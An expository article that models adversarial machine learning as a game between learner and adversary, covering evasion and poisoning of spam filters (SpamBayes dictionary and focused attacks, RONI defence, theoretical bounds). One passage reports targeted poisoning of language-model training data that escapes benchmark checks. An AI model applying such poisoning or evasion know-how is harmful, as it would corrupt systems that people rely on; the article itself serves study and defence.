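# Games between a learner and an adversary: the learner's loss and the adversary's cost

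## How the game and its two cost functions are written down

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that deals with opponents who produce data in response to the system that will evaluate it. Spam filtering is the usual example. An email provider trains a filter on past messages, and spam senders notice that their mail no longer arrives and rewrite it until enough gets through. Payment fraud and network intrusion follow much the same pattern. Researchers describe such situations as games in the economist's sense, where each player makes a choice and the choices together determine each player's cost.

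The *learner* chooses a predictive model, or the procedure that will produce one. The *adversary* chooses or alters data. Papers from computer security tend to use "defender" and "attacker" for these roles. An *instance*, written x, is a single input, here one email. Its true label y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A filter is a function f that gives every instance a predicted label f(x). It can err by passing spam (a false negative) or by blocking legitimate mail (a false positive).

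Each player also has a *cost function*, which assigns each outcome of the game a number that the player wants to keep small. In much of the literature, the adversary's cost is the learner's cost with the sign reversed. That makes the game *zero-sum*, since whatever one player loses the other gains. This describes spam senders only roughly, because they want sales and care about a filter's mistakes only to the extent that those mistakes bring sales. In a *general-sum* game, the two costs need not add up to zero, and the players may have some interests in common. The choice of game affects which attack the model predicts and can affect which filter is best under the model.

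### The learner's loss

Without an adversary the learner has an ordinary statistical problem: from some family Ω of possible filters, pick the one that will make the fewest mistakes on new mail. A *loss function* ℓ scores each prediction against the truth. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when f(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree, so that its sum over a set of messages is the number of errors. Nobody has tomorrow's mail to train on. The learner therefore sums the loss over a training set of old messages and looks for the filter f in Ω that minimises

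Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f).

The term ρ(f) grows with the complexity of the filter, and the number λ sets how heavily complexity counts. If λ were zero and the family of filters were rich enough, the learner could choose a filter that had memorised the old messages.

The error count is awkward to minimise because a small change to a filter's internal weights usually alters no prediction, so the count doesn't indicate which changes would improve the filter. In practice the learner minimises a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is small for confident correct predictions and large for confident wrong ones. A common choice is the logistic loss. If the filter gives each message a score, with positive meaning spam, then a spam message that scores 2 has a logistic loss of ln(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13. At a score of −2 the loss would be about 2.13, while the 0-1 loss would be 1. The surrogate loss is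 computed from the score and the 0-1 loss from the predicted label. Neither uses the message itself, so two spam messages with the same score always incur the same loss.

All of this depends on the assumption that new mail resembles old mail or, in statistical terms, that training and test data come from the same distribution. An adversary deliberately breaks that assumption. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) treated the broken assumption as the central problem of secure learning and described the contest between the two players as a game with explicit moves.

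### The evasion game

An *evasion attack* alters inputs after training so that the trained filter misclassifies them. Barreno and colleagues call attacks that do not change the training data "exploratory", and they describe the game for such attacks as follows.

1. The learner chooses a training procedure H, which turns any data set into a filter. One example is a support vector machine (a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes) with particular settings.
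2. The adversary chooses a procedure A_E for generating test data.
3. A training set X comes from a fixed distribution P_T, which the players may not know.
4. Training produces the filter f = H(X).
5. The adversary's procedure takes X and f and returns a test distribution, P_E = A_E(X, f).
6. A test set E comes from P_E, and the total cost is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in E.

Both players commit to their procedures by the end of step 2, before any data exist, and make no choices after that. The adversary's procedure A_E takes the finished filter f as an input, so the test data can depend on the filter, but the learner cannot revise the filter in response.

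The adversary's knowledge of X and f ranges from complete to limited. An adversary that knows little has to learn about the filter by sending test messages and watching which ones arrive, which is a probing attack. Barreno and colleagues generally assume that the adversary knows the training algorithm and often some or all of the training data, following the usual security principle that it is better to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. They also define a companion game for *poisoning attacks*, in which the adversary chooses a second procedure that shapes the training data.

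The cost C in step 6 depends on the instance as well as the true and predicted labels, whereas the loss ℓ depends only on the labels. The loss is never negative, and with two possible labels it consists of four numbers, one for each combination of truth and prediction. The cost consists of four numbers for every possible email, and some of them may be negative, meaning a benefit. A missed advertisement for watches and a missed message that tricks somebody out of a bank password can therefore differ a thousandfold under C, though they count the same under the 0-1 loss.

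The players incur C, but the learner trains on ℓ, which approximates it. Barreno and colleagues' reason is that the true cost often can't be represented "precisely and efficiently". This seems right for spam, where a provider can get people to label messages but would have a hard time quantifying the harm each one does. In practice, the learner therefore replaces the true cost with a loss on labels, then replaces that loss with a smooth surrogate.

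The range of possible attacks is another reason C has to include the instance. The 2010 paper sorts attacks by their aim, which gives the cost function its general shape. An attack meant to get spam through puts high cost (to the learner) on false negatives, while an attack meant to make the filter useless puts it on false positives. Four numbers are enough to express either of those. But an adversary may want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's order confirmation, and no function of two labels can single that message out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) restated the game with a simpler last step, which only compares f(x) with y for each test instance. The dependence on the instance is then part of the verbal description of the adversary, whose aim determines which instances the filter should get wrong.

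The 2010 game has two players and one cost function, C. Barreno and colleagues assume, "for ease of exposition", that every cost to the learner corresponds to a similar benefit for the adversary, and they add that their arguments extend easily to arbitrary cost functions. This is fair for classifying attacks, which was their purpose. But if the costs are not opposites, the adversary may not choose the attack that most damages the learner, so solving the game requires working out which attack it would choose.

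### Where the adversary's cost departs from the learner's loss

Consider a sender who has a message x, rewrites it as x′ and sends it. A simple cost function for this sender is

c(x, x′) − v(x) · d(x′),

where v(x) is what delivery is worth, c(x, x′) is the *manipulation cost* of turning x into x′, and d(x′) is 1 if the filter passes the rewritten message and 0 if it blocks it. Set every v(x) to 1 and every c(x, x′) to 0. For spam, the sender's cost is then −1 whenever the filter errs and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the learner's 0-1 loss with its sign reversed. The zero-sum game is the special case in which nothing about the message matters except its label.

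Real messages differ in value. A sender with one profitable campaign and a hundred that earn little will put the effort of rewriting into the profitable one, even if some of the others would be easier to get through. An adversary who only counted errors would rewrite the easier ones instead.

Rewriting a message also adds to the adversary's cost. Barreno and colleagues point out that an obfuscated message may be less effective at generating sales, which may limit how much obfuscation is practical. A manipulation cost does not fit neatly into C(x, f(x), y), because C takes the message as it arrives, whereas the cost of rewriting depends on the original message. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, handle this by adding a separate term to the adversary's cost, which grows with the distance between the original distribution of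 mail and the altered one. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 textbook that shares its title with the earlier paper, instead define the adversary's cost on the instance alone. The quantity of interest is then the lowest cost among all the instances that the classifier lets pass.

The true label does not appear in the sender's formula, because a sender wants a message delivered whether or not the provider would call it spam. For spam, this makes no difference, since delivering it is always an error by the provider. For legitimate mail, it means that the two players want the same outcome. A shop that sends order confirmations wants them to arrive, and so does the provider. This matters in the model of Brückner and colleagues, where a single adversary stands for all senders, honest and abusive. It also matters in research on strategic classification, which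 studies people who adapt to decisions about loans, jobs or college places. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes the standard version, in which every applicant wants a positive decision, so the applicants who deserve one are on the learner's side and only the others work against the learner.

Giving the learner a loss and the adversary a data-dependent cost is partly a modelling choice. The learner's true cost can also depend on the instance, which is why C includes x. Brückner and colleagues give both players weights that vary with the message. They explain the learner's weights by the provider's business, where blocking legitimate mail can be critical and missed spam adds processing and storage costs that depend on the size of the message. A provider who knew these figures could train on them. The players' costs would still differ, because the provider's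 costs grow with the amount of data and the sender's income grows with sales, and there is no reason for the two to be proportional. The provider also doesn't bear the sender's cost of rewriting messages.

### Best responses, minimax and equilibria

Let f be the learner's filter and a the adversary's move, such as a way of rewriting a batch of spam. Let L(f, a) be the learner's total cost when the filter is f and the adversary plays a, and let K(f, a) be the adversary's total cost. A *best response* to the filter f is a move a that minimises K(f, a). Similarly, a best response to the move a is a filter f that minimises L(f, a).

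The *minimax strategy* is the filter f with the smallest worst-case loss, where the worst case is the largest value of L(f, a) over all the adversary's moves a. Calculating it doesn't require K, so a learner can follow a minimax strategy without knowing what the adversary wants.

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the learner leads by committing to a filter, and the adversary sees it and plays a best response. The learner anticipates this and picks the filter that gives the lowest L after the response, with some rule for ties. A *Nash equilibrium* has no leader and is a pair (f, a) in which each move is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

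The three differ in the following small example. A sender has a batch of ten spam messages and gains 1 for each one delivered. Rewording the whole batch costs the sender 3. The provider can install a strict filter or a mild one, and its cost is the number of spam messages that arrive. The example ignores legitimate mail.

| | Sender leaves the spam plain | Sender rewords the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 1 arrives; sender's profit 1 | 5 arrive; sender's profit 2 |
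| Mild filter | 4 arrive; sender's profit 4 | 6 arrive; sender's profit 3 |

At worst, 5 spam messages arrive under the strict filter and 6 under the mild one, so the minimax strategy is the strict filter. It is also the Nash choice, because it lets fewer messages through whatever the sender does. The sender's best response to it is to reword the spam, and 5 messages arrive. If the provider can commit to the mild filter and let the sender see it, the sender does better by leaving the spam plain. Then only 4 messages arrive, and the sender's profit rises from 2 to 4. Both players gain, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. If the sender cared only about the number of deliveries and rewording were free, the sender would reword against either filter, and all three solutions would pick the strict one.

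A provider that chooses the mild filter is relying on an assumption about the sender's costs. If rewording cost 1 instead of 3, the sender would reword messages to get past the filter, 6 messages would get through, and the provider would have done better with the strict filter.

Which solution fits depends largely on what each player knows. The Stackelberg model suits a follower with full information about the filter. Brückner and colleagues regard this as a pessimistic approximation in most cases, because neither email providers nor card companies publish a full account of their defences. They study simultaneous play instead, and say the Nash equilibrium is good advice only if both players know both cost functions and act rationally, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are two, and each player prepares for a different one, the resulting combination can be arbitrarily bad for both.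 They accept minimax when the players' costs are opposed and call it "overly pessimistic" otherwise.

### What minimax guarantees, and what it leaves out

Pessimism does buy something. Suppose a filter f has worst-case loss V over a set M of moves available to the adversary. Then for any move a in M,

L(f, a) ≤ max over a′ in M of L(f, a′) = V.

Whatever the adversary wants, it must pick a move from M, and no move in M gives the learner a loss greater than V. The proof doesn't use the adversary's cost function K, so the guarantee holds even if the learner is wrong about the adversary's motives.

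The guarantee depends on M, so an adversary who finds a kind of rewriting that the modeller left out may do more damage than V. The guarantee also holds only for the quantity L that the learner used in the calculation. If L counts errors, V bounds the number of spam messages that arrive but not the harm they do, since one message may do more damage than all the rest. A learner who knows that no single message does more than w units of harm can still bound the total harm by wV.

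Ehrenberg and colleagues reach the same guarantee from the opposite direction, starting with a collection of opponents who all have the same moves but different utilities. A utility assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of true and predicted label. They show that training against the worst-case adversary is equivalent to training against the worst opponent in this collection. This holds because the collection includes the opponent who gains from every error, and by the inequality above no other opponent can do more harm. Their utilities depend only on labels, so their result doesn't cover a message's value or the cost of altering it, though the one-line proof covers both.

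They also measured how much room the guarantee can leave. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained for the worst case was right 45.5% of the time against an adversary who profited from any error. Against opponents who wanted three particular wrong labels for each class it was right 58.5% of the time on average, and against opponents who wanted only one it was right 69.9% of the time. On unaltered pictures it scored 79.8%, where an ordinarily trained classifier scored 93.1%. So the worst-case classifier did better against opponents with narrower aims, as the inequality leads one to expect, but its training cost 13.3 points of accuracy when nobody attacked. (The 45.5% is itself a measurement with attacks that the experimenters could compute. A stronger attack might push it lower.)

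The guarantee says how bad things can get under a given filter. It may say nothing about which of two filters to install. Take three spam messages, with these values to their sender and these costs of rewriting each one so that it passes:

| Message | Worth if it arrives | Cost to pass filter one | Cost to pass filter two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

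If the adversary only wants to cause errors and can use any rewriting in the table, it gets all three messages through either filter. The worst-case loss is therefore 3 for both, so a minimax learner has no reason to prefer either.

A profit-seeking sender sends only the messages that bring in more than they cost. Under filter one, message A brings a profit of 9 − 4 = 5 and message C brings 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while message B would lose 1, so two messages arrive. Under filter two, message A would lose 1 and message B would lose 0.5, so only message C arrives. If the provider commits to a filter and the sender responds, filter two is better for the provider, and the sender's profit falls from 5.5 to 0.5. The difference between the filters comes entirely from the sender's values and costs, which the minimax calculation leaves out.

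A modeller can bring the rewriting costs back into a minimax analysis by capping them, so that the adversary may use any rewriting that costs no more than the cap. With a cap of 4 per message, all three messages can get past filter one and two of them can get past filter two. With a cap of 3.5, only message C can get past filter one, while B and C can get past filter two. The analysis now distinguishes the filters, but lowering the cap from 4 to 3.5 reverses their ranking, and the minimax calculation does not determine where to set the cap.

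The profit-seeking model has a similar weakness. If message A is worth 11 and message B 3.6, the sender still gets two messages through filter one, but all three are now profitable under filter two, so filter one is the better choice. Ehrenberg and colleagues propose that a learner with partial knowledge take a middle course by specifying a set of plausible incentives and preparing for the worst opponent within it. In this example, a provider might know only that A is worth between 8 and 12, B between 2 and 3.8, and C exactly 1. Filter one then lets two messages through whatever the true values are, while filter two lets through anywhere from one to three, so a cautious provider would install filter one.

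## Poisoning the SpamBayes filter

Many spam filters retrain regularly on the mail they receive, so spam senders can influence the filter. Barreno and colleagues model such poisoning attacks with a second game. It differs from the evasion game only in that the adversary chooses a procedure A_T, which determines the training distribution P_T, as well as the procedure A_E for the test data. Neither player could influence P_T in the evasion game.

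Barreno and colleagues mostly study adversaries who control a small part of the training data, and ask how small a part is enough to harm the learner. An adversary who wrote all the data would leave the learner with almost nothing to learn from.

### How the aim shapes the cost

Write w(x) for what the learner loses when the filter errs on message x. The adversary's aim determines where w is large.

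| Aim | One message | Many messages |
|---|---|---|
| Get spam delivered | w is large for one planned spam message | w is spread over spam in general |
| Get legitimate mail blocked | w is large for one legitimate message, such as a rival's bid | w is spread over legitimate mail in general |

A spammer can prepare the filter for a planned campaign by first sending harmless-looking mail that contains the same words. Barreno and colleagues give the example of the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", whose words can be rearranged into the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only records which words occur treats the two messages the same, so training it on enough copies of the innocent one as legitimate mail would let the pitch through.

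The experiments targeted legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. The 2010 paper extended the tests.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words. For a given word, let s be the share of spam training messages that contain it and h the share of legitimate ones. The word's raw score is s / (s + h), so a word that occurs only in spam scores 1. If few training messages contain the word, SpamBayes pulls the score towards a default value.

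To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 tokens with the scores furthest from 0.5, leaving out any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores f₁, …, fₙ by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging several independent significance tests:

P = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln fᵢ),  Q = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − fᵢ)),  I = (1 + P − Q) / 2.

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. When the word scores are near 1, P is close to 1 and Q is close to 0, so the message score I approaches 1. By default, SpamBayes delivers messages that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure". Nelson and colleagues regard an unsure label on legitimate mail as nearly as bad as a spam label, because the user has to look for the message.

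The attacker in these experiments can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. Every attack email enters the training set labelled as spam. That label is correct, so careful labelling by hand offers no protection.

A few such emails can greatly change the score of a rare word, but they have little effect on common words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "tender" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.004) = 0.2. If the attacker adds 100 spam emails that contain the word, the fraction of spam containing it rises to 105/5,100 and the score rises to about 0.84. A word that occurs in 500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages also starts at 0.2, but the same attack raises its score to only about 0.23.

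In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when a word's score rises. Nelson and colleagues use these two properties to derive the best attack. The attacker wants to maximise the expected score of the next legitimate message, given some beliefs about which words it will contain. An attacker who knows nothing about that message should include every possible word, which is the dictionary attack, while one who knows its text needs only the words in it, which is the focused attack.

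### Blocking mail in general

In the dictionary attack, a spam sender sends emails that contain a whole vocabulary, to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off. The sender's advertisements then arrive too. A spam sender can therefore profit from false positives without caring about the blocked messages.

Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built largely on the email archive of the energy company Enron. They built attack emails from a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and from a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups, which includes slang and common misspellings. They also simulated an ideal attack that covers every token. With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, about 100 attack emails (1%) built from the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate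 mail.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the attacks on training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with the attacker controlling 1% of them, and measured the effect on legitimate mail.

| Attack | Delivered | Unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The 1% figure is a share of messages and understates the attacker's share of the text. In the larger training set, 204 Usenet attack emails (2% of the messages) contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A provider that looked at message length would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

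Both papers test a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains one filter with a candidate message and one without it, then compares their errors on a quiz set of messages with known labels. In the 2010 version, the training and quiz samples had 100 messages each. RONI rejected a candidate if its damage to accuracy was more than three standard deviations beyond the median for ordinary mail.

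RONI caught every dictionary email, and the filter went back to delivering 95% of legitimate mail. RONI also rejected about 3% of harmless training messages. Without any attack, this lowered the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam correctly labelled from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good. The main practical drawback was that computing time rose about a hundredfold in an unoptimised version. Barreno and colleagues also warn that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter most needs to be trained on.

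Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence, which resets the two thresholds after each training run. It stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all spam as unsure, even with 1% contamination.

### Blocking one message

The focused attack is meant for someone like a contractor who wants a competitor's bid to go missing. The contractor sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, with a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper calls 300 emails 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

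In the 2010 experiments the attacker controlled 1% of about 1,000 messages, or some ten emails. RONI was much less help here.

| Target's words guessed | Targets delivered, no defence | Targets delivered, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words, and only 25% even when the attacker knew every word. Barreno and colleagues say this is because the focused attack aims at a future message that may resemble nothing in the quiz set, whereas a dictionary email changes the scores of words in nearly every message. A better-informed attack includes more words, so it overlaps with more of the quiz set and RONI catches it more often.

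RONI's underlying problem is that it measures average error. Suppose 10,000 legitimate messages arrive in a year and the poisoned filter wrongly blocks one of them, a bid for a contract worth a million dollars. The error rate on legitimate mail rises by 0.01 of a percentage point, which no provider would notice, but that one message accounts for the contractor's whole gain and the victim's whole loss. Weighting each error by its cost would correct the average, but RONI would still fail because the bid arrives after the filter is trained and so can't be in the quiz set.

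### A limit that applies to every learner

SpamBayes is one learner, and a better one might resist poisoning more successfully. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved in 1993 that there is a limit to how much better. They use a standard definition of learning, known as "probably approximately correct", which requires the learner to find, with high probability, a classifier with error below ε, whatever distribution the data come from. With probability β, the adversary replaces a training example with one of its own. Kearns and Li show that for nearly every family of classifiers the adversary can prevent learning to error ε once

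β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

The proof uses two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. Rule c₁ counts message u as spam and message z as legitimate, while rule c₂ does the reverse. Both rules count a third message v as spam. If c₁ is correct, let spam consist of u with probability ε and v the rest of the time, and let the adversary insert z, labelled spam, whenever it can. If c₂ is correct, swap u and z. The spam examples that reach the learner then have these frequencies:

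| Correct rule | u | v | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | (1 − β)ε | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | β |
| c₂ | β | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | (1 − β)ε |

The rows are identical when β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε / (1 + ε). The same construction works for the legitimate examples. The learner's data are now the same whichever rule is correct, and a classifier that labels u and z correctly under c₁ gets both wrong under c₂. Each mistake has probability ε, so the learner must fail under at least one of the rules. An adversary with a larger β can leave some examples unchanged.

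For 90% accuracy, then, the adversary must control less than about 9.1% of the examples. An adversary who controls a fraction β of the examples can rule out any guarantee of an error below β / (1 − β), which is about 1.01% when β is 1%. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail at that level of contamination, so most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns and not from any general limit.

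The limit holds for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same message. A classifier that labels u and z by coin toss is wrong about each only half the time. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that randomised classifiers can get arbitrarily close to half the old error, ½ · β / (1 − β), with a reasonable amount of data. Earlier work had shown that no learner can do better.

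None of this uses a model of what the adversary wants. Kearns and Li assume only an opponent who aims "to foil the learning algorithm", has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. A sender who gains nothing from confusion about u and z has no reason to mount this attack, so the theorem may overstate the harm a particular opponent would do. It can also understate the harm, because it measures harm by the probability of an error. A filter with an error of 0.5% meets a target of 1% even if it always blocks the contract bid.

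### Combining filters over many rounds

Barreno and colleagues also consider a learner who faces the adversary repeatedly and can't trust the training data at all. The learner has M "experts", which may be filters built with different weaknesses in mind. In each of K rounds, the learner updates its rule for combining the experts, the adversary chooses a distribution for the next message, and the experts make predictions. The learner combines these into its own prediction and incurs a loss for any error. The adversary can change its strategy each round based on earlier rounds.

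The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight. If the learner makes 300 errors and the best expert makes 200, the regret is 100. Barreno and colleagues report that in some versions of the game, a learner can make its average regret approach zero as K grows.

Exponential weighting, a standard method for doing this, starts every expert with a weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−rℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round, between 0 and 1, and r is a small positive number. In each round, the learner follows an expert picked at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

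The bound on regret comes from tracking the total weight W, which starts at M. Let L* be the best expert's total loss and L the learner's expected total loss. At the end W is at least e^(−rL*), because it includes the best expert's weight. In a round where the learner's expected loss is q, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that W is multiplied by at most e^(−rq + r²/8). Over K rounds this gives

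e^(−rL*) ≤ M · e^(−rL + Kr²/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln M)/r + Kr/8.

Setting r = √(8 ln M / K) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ √(K ln M / 2).

With 10 experts and 10,000 messages, the learner can expect to make at most about 107 more errors than the best expert, or roughly 1.1 per hundred messages. With a million messages, the bound is about 1,073, or 1.1 per thousand. In the 10,000-message case, r is about 0.043, so each error reduces an expert's weight by around 4%, and an expert that has made 100 more errors than the best has about a seventieth of the best expert's weight.

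Like the minimax guarantee, this bound holds whatever the adversary's costs are, because the inequalities are true for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1. The bound requires only that the adversary choose each message before learning which expert the learner has drawn in that round.

A learner can have low regret and still lose an important message. If all ten filters block the contract bid, the learner blocks it too, and its regret doesn't change because the best expert made the same mistake. If one filter would have delivered the bid but had a low weight, the round adds at most 1 to regret measured in errors. Measuring loss in money doesn't help much, because the regret bound must then be multiplied by the largest possible loss in a round. If one message is worth 1,000 and the other 9,999 are worth 1 each, the bound rises to about 107,000, which is more than the 10,999 that all the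 messages are worth together.

Barreno and colleagues suggest designing a new expert whenever an attack succeeds and adding it to the set. This is sensible against a sender who repeats the same trick on thousands of messages, but it comes too late against someone who only wanted to block one bid.

### Average and targeted harm in recent research

The same gap between average and targeted error appears outside email. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on an acoustic vehicle classifier in which changing 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points if accuracy on the other classes didn't fall.

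Language models show a similar pattern. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models before and after an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data to affect particular tasks. On three standard tests of general ability, scores changed by 1.0 percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4, and 16 of the 36 scores rose slightly. A developer who checked only those tests would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

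Theorists have now studied how much more a targeted attacker can do. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) analyze a game in which the adversary sees the training set and the one test instance, and may then alter a fraction β of the training examples. The learner's best achievable error depends on how flexible its family of classifiers is, as measured by the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of instances that the family can label in every possible way. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) had already proved, in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, that if some classifier in the family is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to dβ. In that case, the error against an adversary who doesn't know the test instance is about β.

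The extra factor arises because an adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose a learner must learn ten unrelated facts from 1,000 examples, with 100 for each fact. An adversary who may alter ten examples controls 1% of the data, but if it knows which fact matters, it can alter 10% of the examples for that fact. The focused attack on SpamBayes works in much the same way, by using all its emails to target the words of one message. The theory guarantees little for large filters. A linear filter with a separate weight for each of 10,000 words has a VC dimension of 10,001, so when β is 1%, dβ is about 100 and the bound on error is useless.

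If no classifier in the family is perfect, the adversary can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 with a small amount of poisoning. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomised learner can keep its error within about √(dβ) of the best classifier's, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do much better. Their learner picks a classifier at random, and the probability of picking each one falls exponentially with that classifier's training error, much like the weighting of experts above. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had already suggested randomisation against targeted attacks, arguing that such attacks depend on how one or a few points are classified.

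These results still average over the possible targets. The test instance is random in the game of Chornomaz and colleagues, whereas a dishonest contractor picks the message that is worth the most. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) similarly objects that experiments usually report a success rate over randomly selected targets, which hides how much harder some instances are to attack than others. The SpamBayes experiments have this limitation too, because they measure how often the focused attack blocks a randomly chosen message. A particular bid may be much easier or harder to block.

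## Evading a spam filter when altering a message has a price

Spam senders more often change their own messages than change the filter by poisoning its training data. Huang and colleagues describe the two usual tactics: disguising the words that look most like spam and adding words that look innocent. Both tactics have a manipulation cost, which *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made part of the game.

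### What each player gains and pays

Their paper works with utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed, so each player wants a large number. A message x consists of features x₁, …, xₙ, such as whether each word of a vocabulary occurs in it. The sender turns x into A(x), which may be x itself, and the filter f labels the result. The expected utilities are

Learner: Σ P(x, y) · [U_L(f(A(x)), y) − m(x)]

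Sender: Σ P(x, y) · [U_S(f(A(x)), y) − c(x, A(x))]

where the sums run over all messages and labels. The term m(x) is what the learner pays to measure the features it uses. This is close to nothing for email, though it would matter in a field like counter-terrorism.

In the experiments, U_L is 1 for a correct label, −1 for a delivered spam message and −10, −100 or −1,000 for a blocked legitimate one. U_S is 20 for a delivered spam message and 0 otherwise. Both depend only on labels, so every delivered spam message is worth the same to its sender. The content of the message affects the manipulation cost c(x, x′), which is the sum of a separate cost for each feature that the sender changes.

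The game is not zero-sum, since blocking a legitimate message can give the learner a loss of 1,000 and gains the spam sender nothing. The model assumes only spam senders alter their mail, which leaves out honest people who would also alter theirs to get past a filter.

### Which messages the sender alters

Suppose the filter blocks a spam message x. A sender who leaves it alone gets U_S(blocked). A sender who changes it into some x′ that passes gets U_S(delivered) − c(x, x′), which is largest for the cheapest version that passes. Call that version x*. Any change that still leaves the message blocked is wasted money. So if v = U_S(delivered) − U_S(blocked) is the gain from getting through, the best response is

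A(x) = x* if the filter blocks x and c(x, x*) < v, and A(x) = x otherwise.

How the sender finds x* depends on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues use naive Bayes, the usual spam filter at the time, which treats the words in a message as independent once the label is known. Each feature then adds a fixed amount to the message's score, ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)], and the filter blocks messages whose score exceeds a threshold. The sender needs the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold or below. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. But if the sender rounds the scores to whole units, it can go through the features one at a time, recording the lowest-cost way found so far to achieve each possible reduction. The sender can also rule out some messages before searching. If no change lowers the score by more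 than r per unit of cost, then no message that exceeds the threshold by more than rv is worth altering.

For a small example, take a filter that looks at two words, "free" and "meeting". Let "free" occur in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and "meeting" in 10% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail. Half of all mail is spam, and blocking a legitimate message costs the learner 10. Blocking a message has the higher expected utility when

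P(spam) − 10 · P(legitimate) > −P(spam) + P(legitimate),

which means that the odds of spam exceed 11/2 = 5.5. (With a penalty of 1,000, they would have to exceed 500.5.) Multiplying the word frequencies gives the first three columns of figures in this table.

| Words present | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Odds of spam | Share of spam after the sender responds | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
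| "free" only | 0.72 | 0.05 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| "meeting" only | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The filter blocks only the messages that contain "free" without "meeting". If the sender pays a price of 1 for each added word and gains 20 from each delivery, it adds "meeting" to every spam message that would be blocked, and all the spam gets through.

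### How the learner allows for the changes

The learner can work out the same best response and correct for it. Legitimate mail has not changed, so P(x′ | legitimate) stays as it was. A spam message x′ that arrives may have started as any message that the sender would turn into x′, which gives the corrected probability

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′.

The learner replaces P(x′ | spam) with this and applies the same threshold. In the example, all spam that used to contain only "free" now contains both words, so the share of spam with both words rises to 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 and the odds rise to 16. The corrected filter blocks messages with both words and delivers messages with "free" alone, since no spam sender would now send them.

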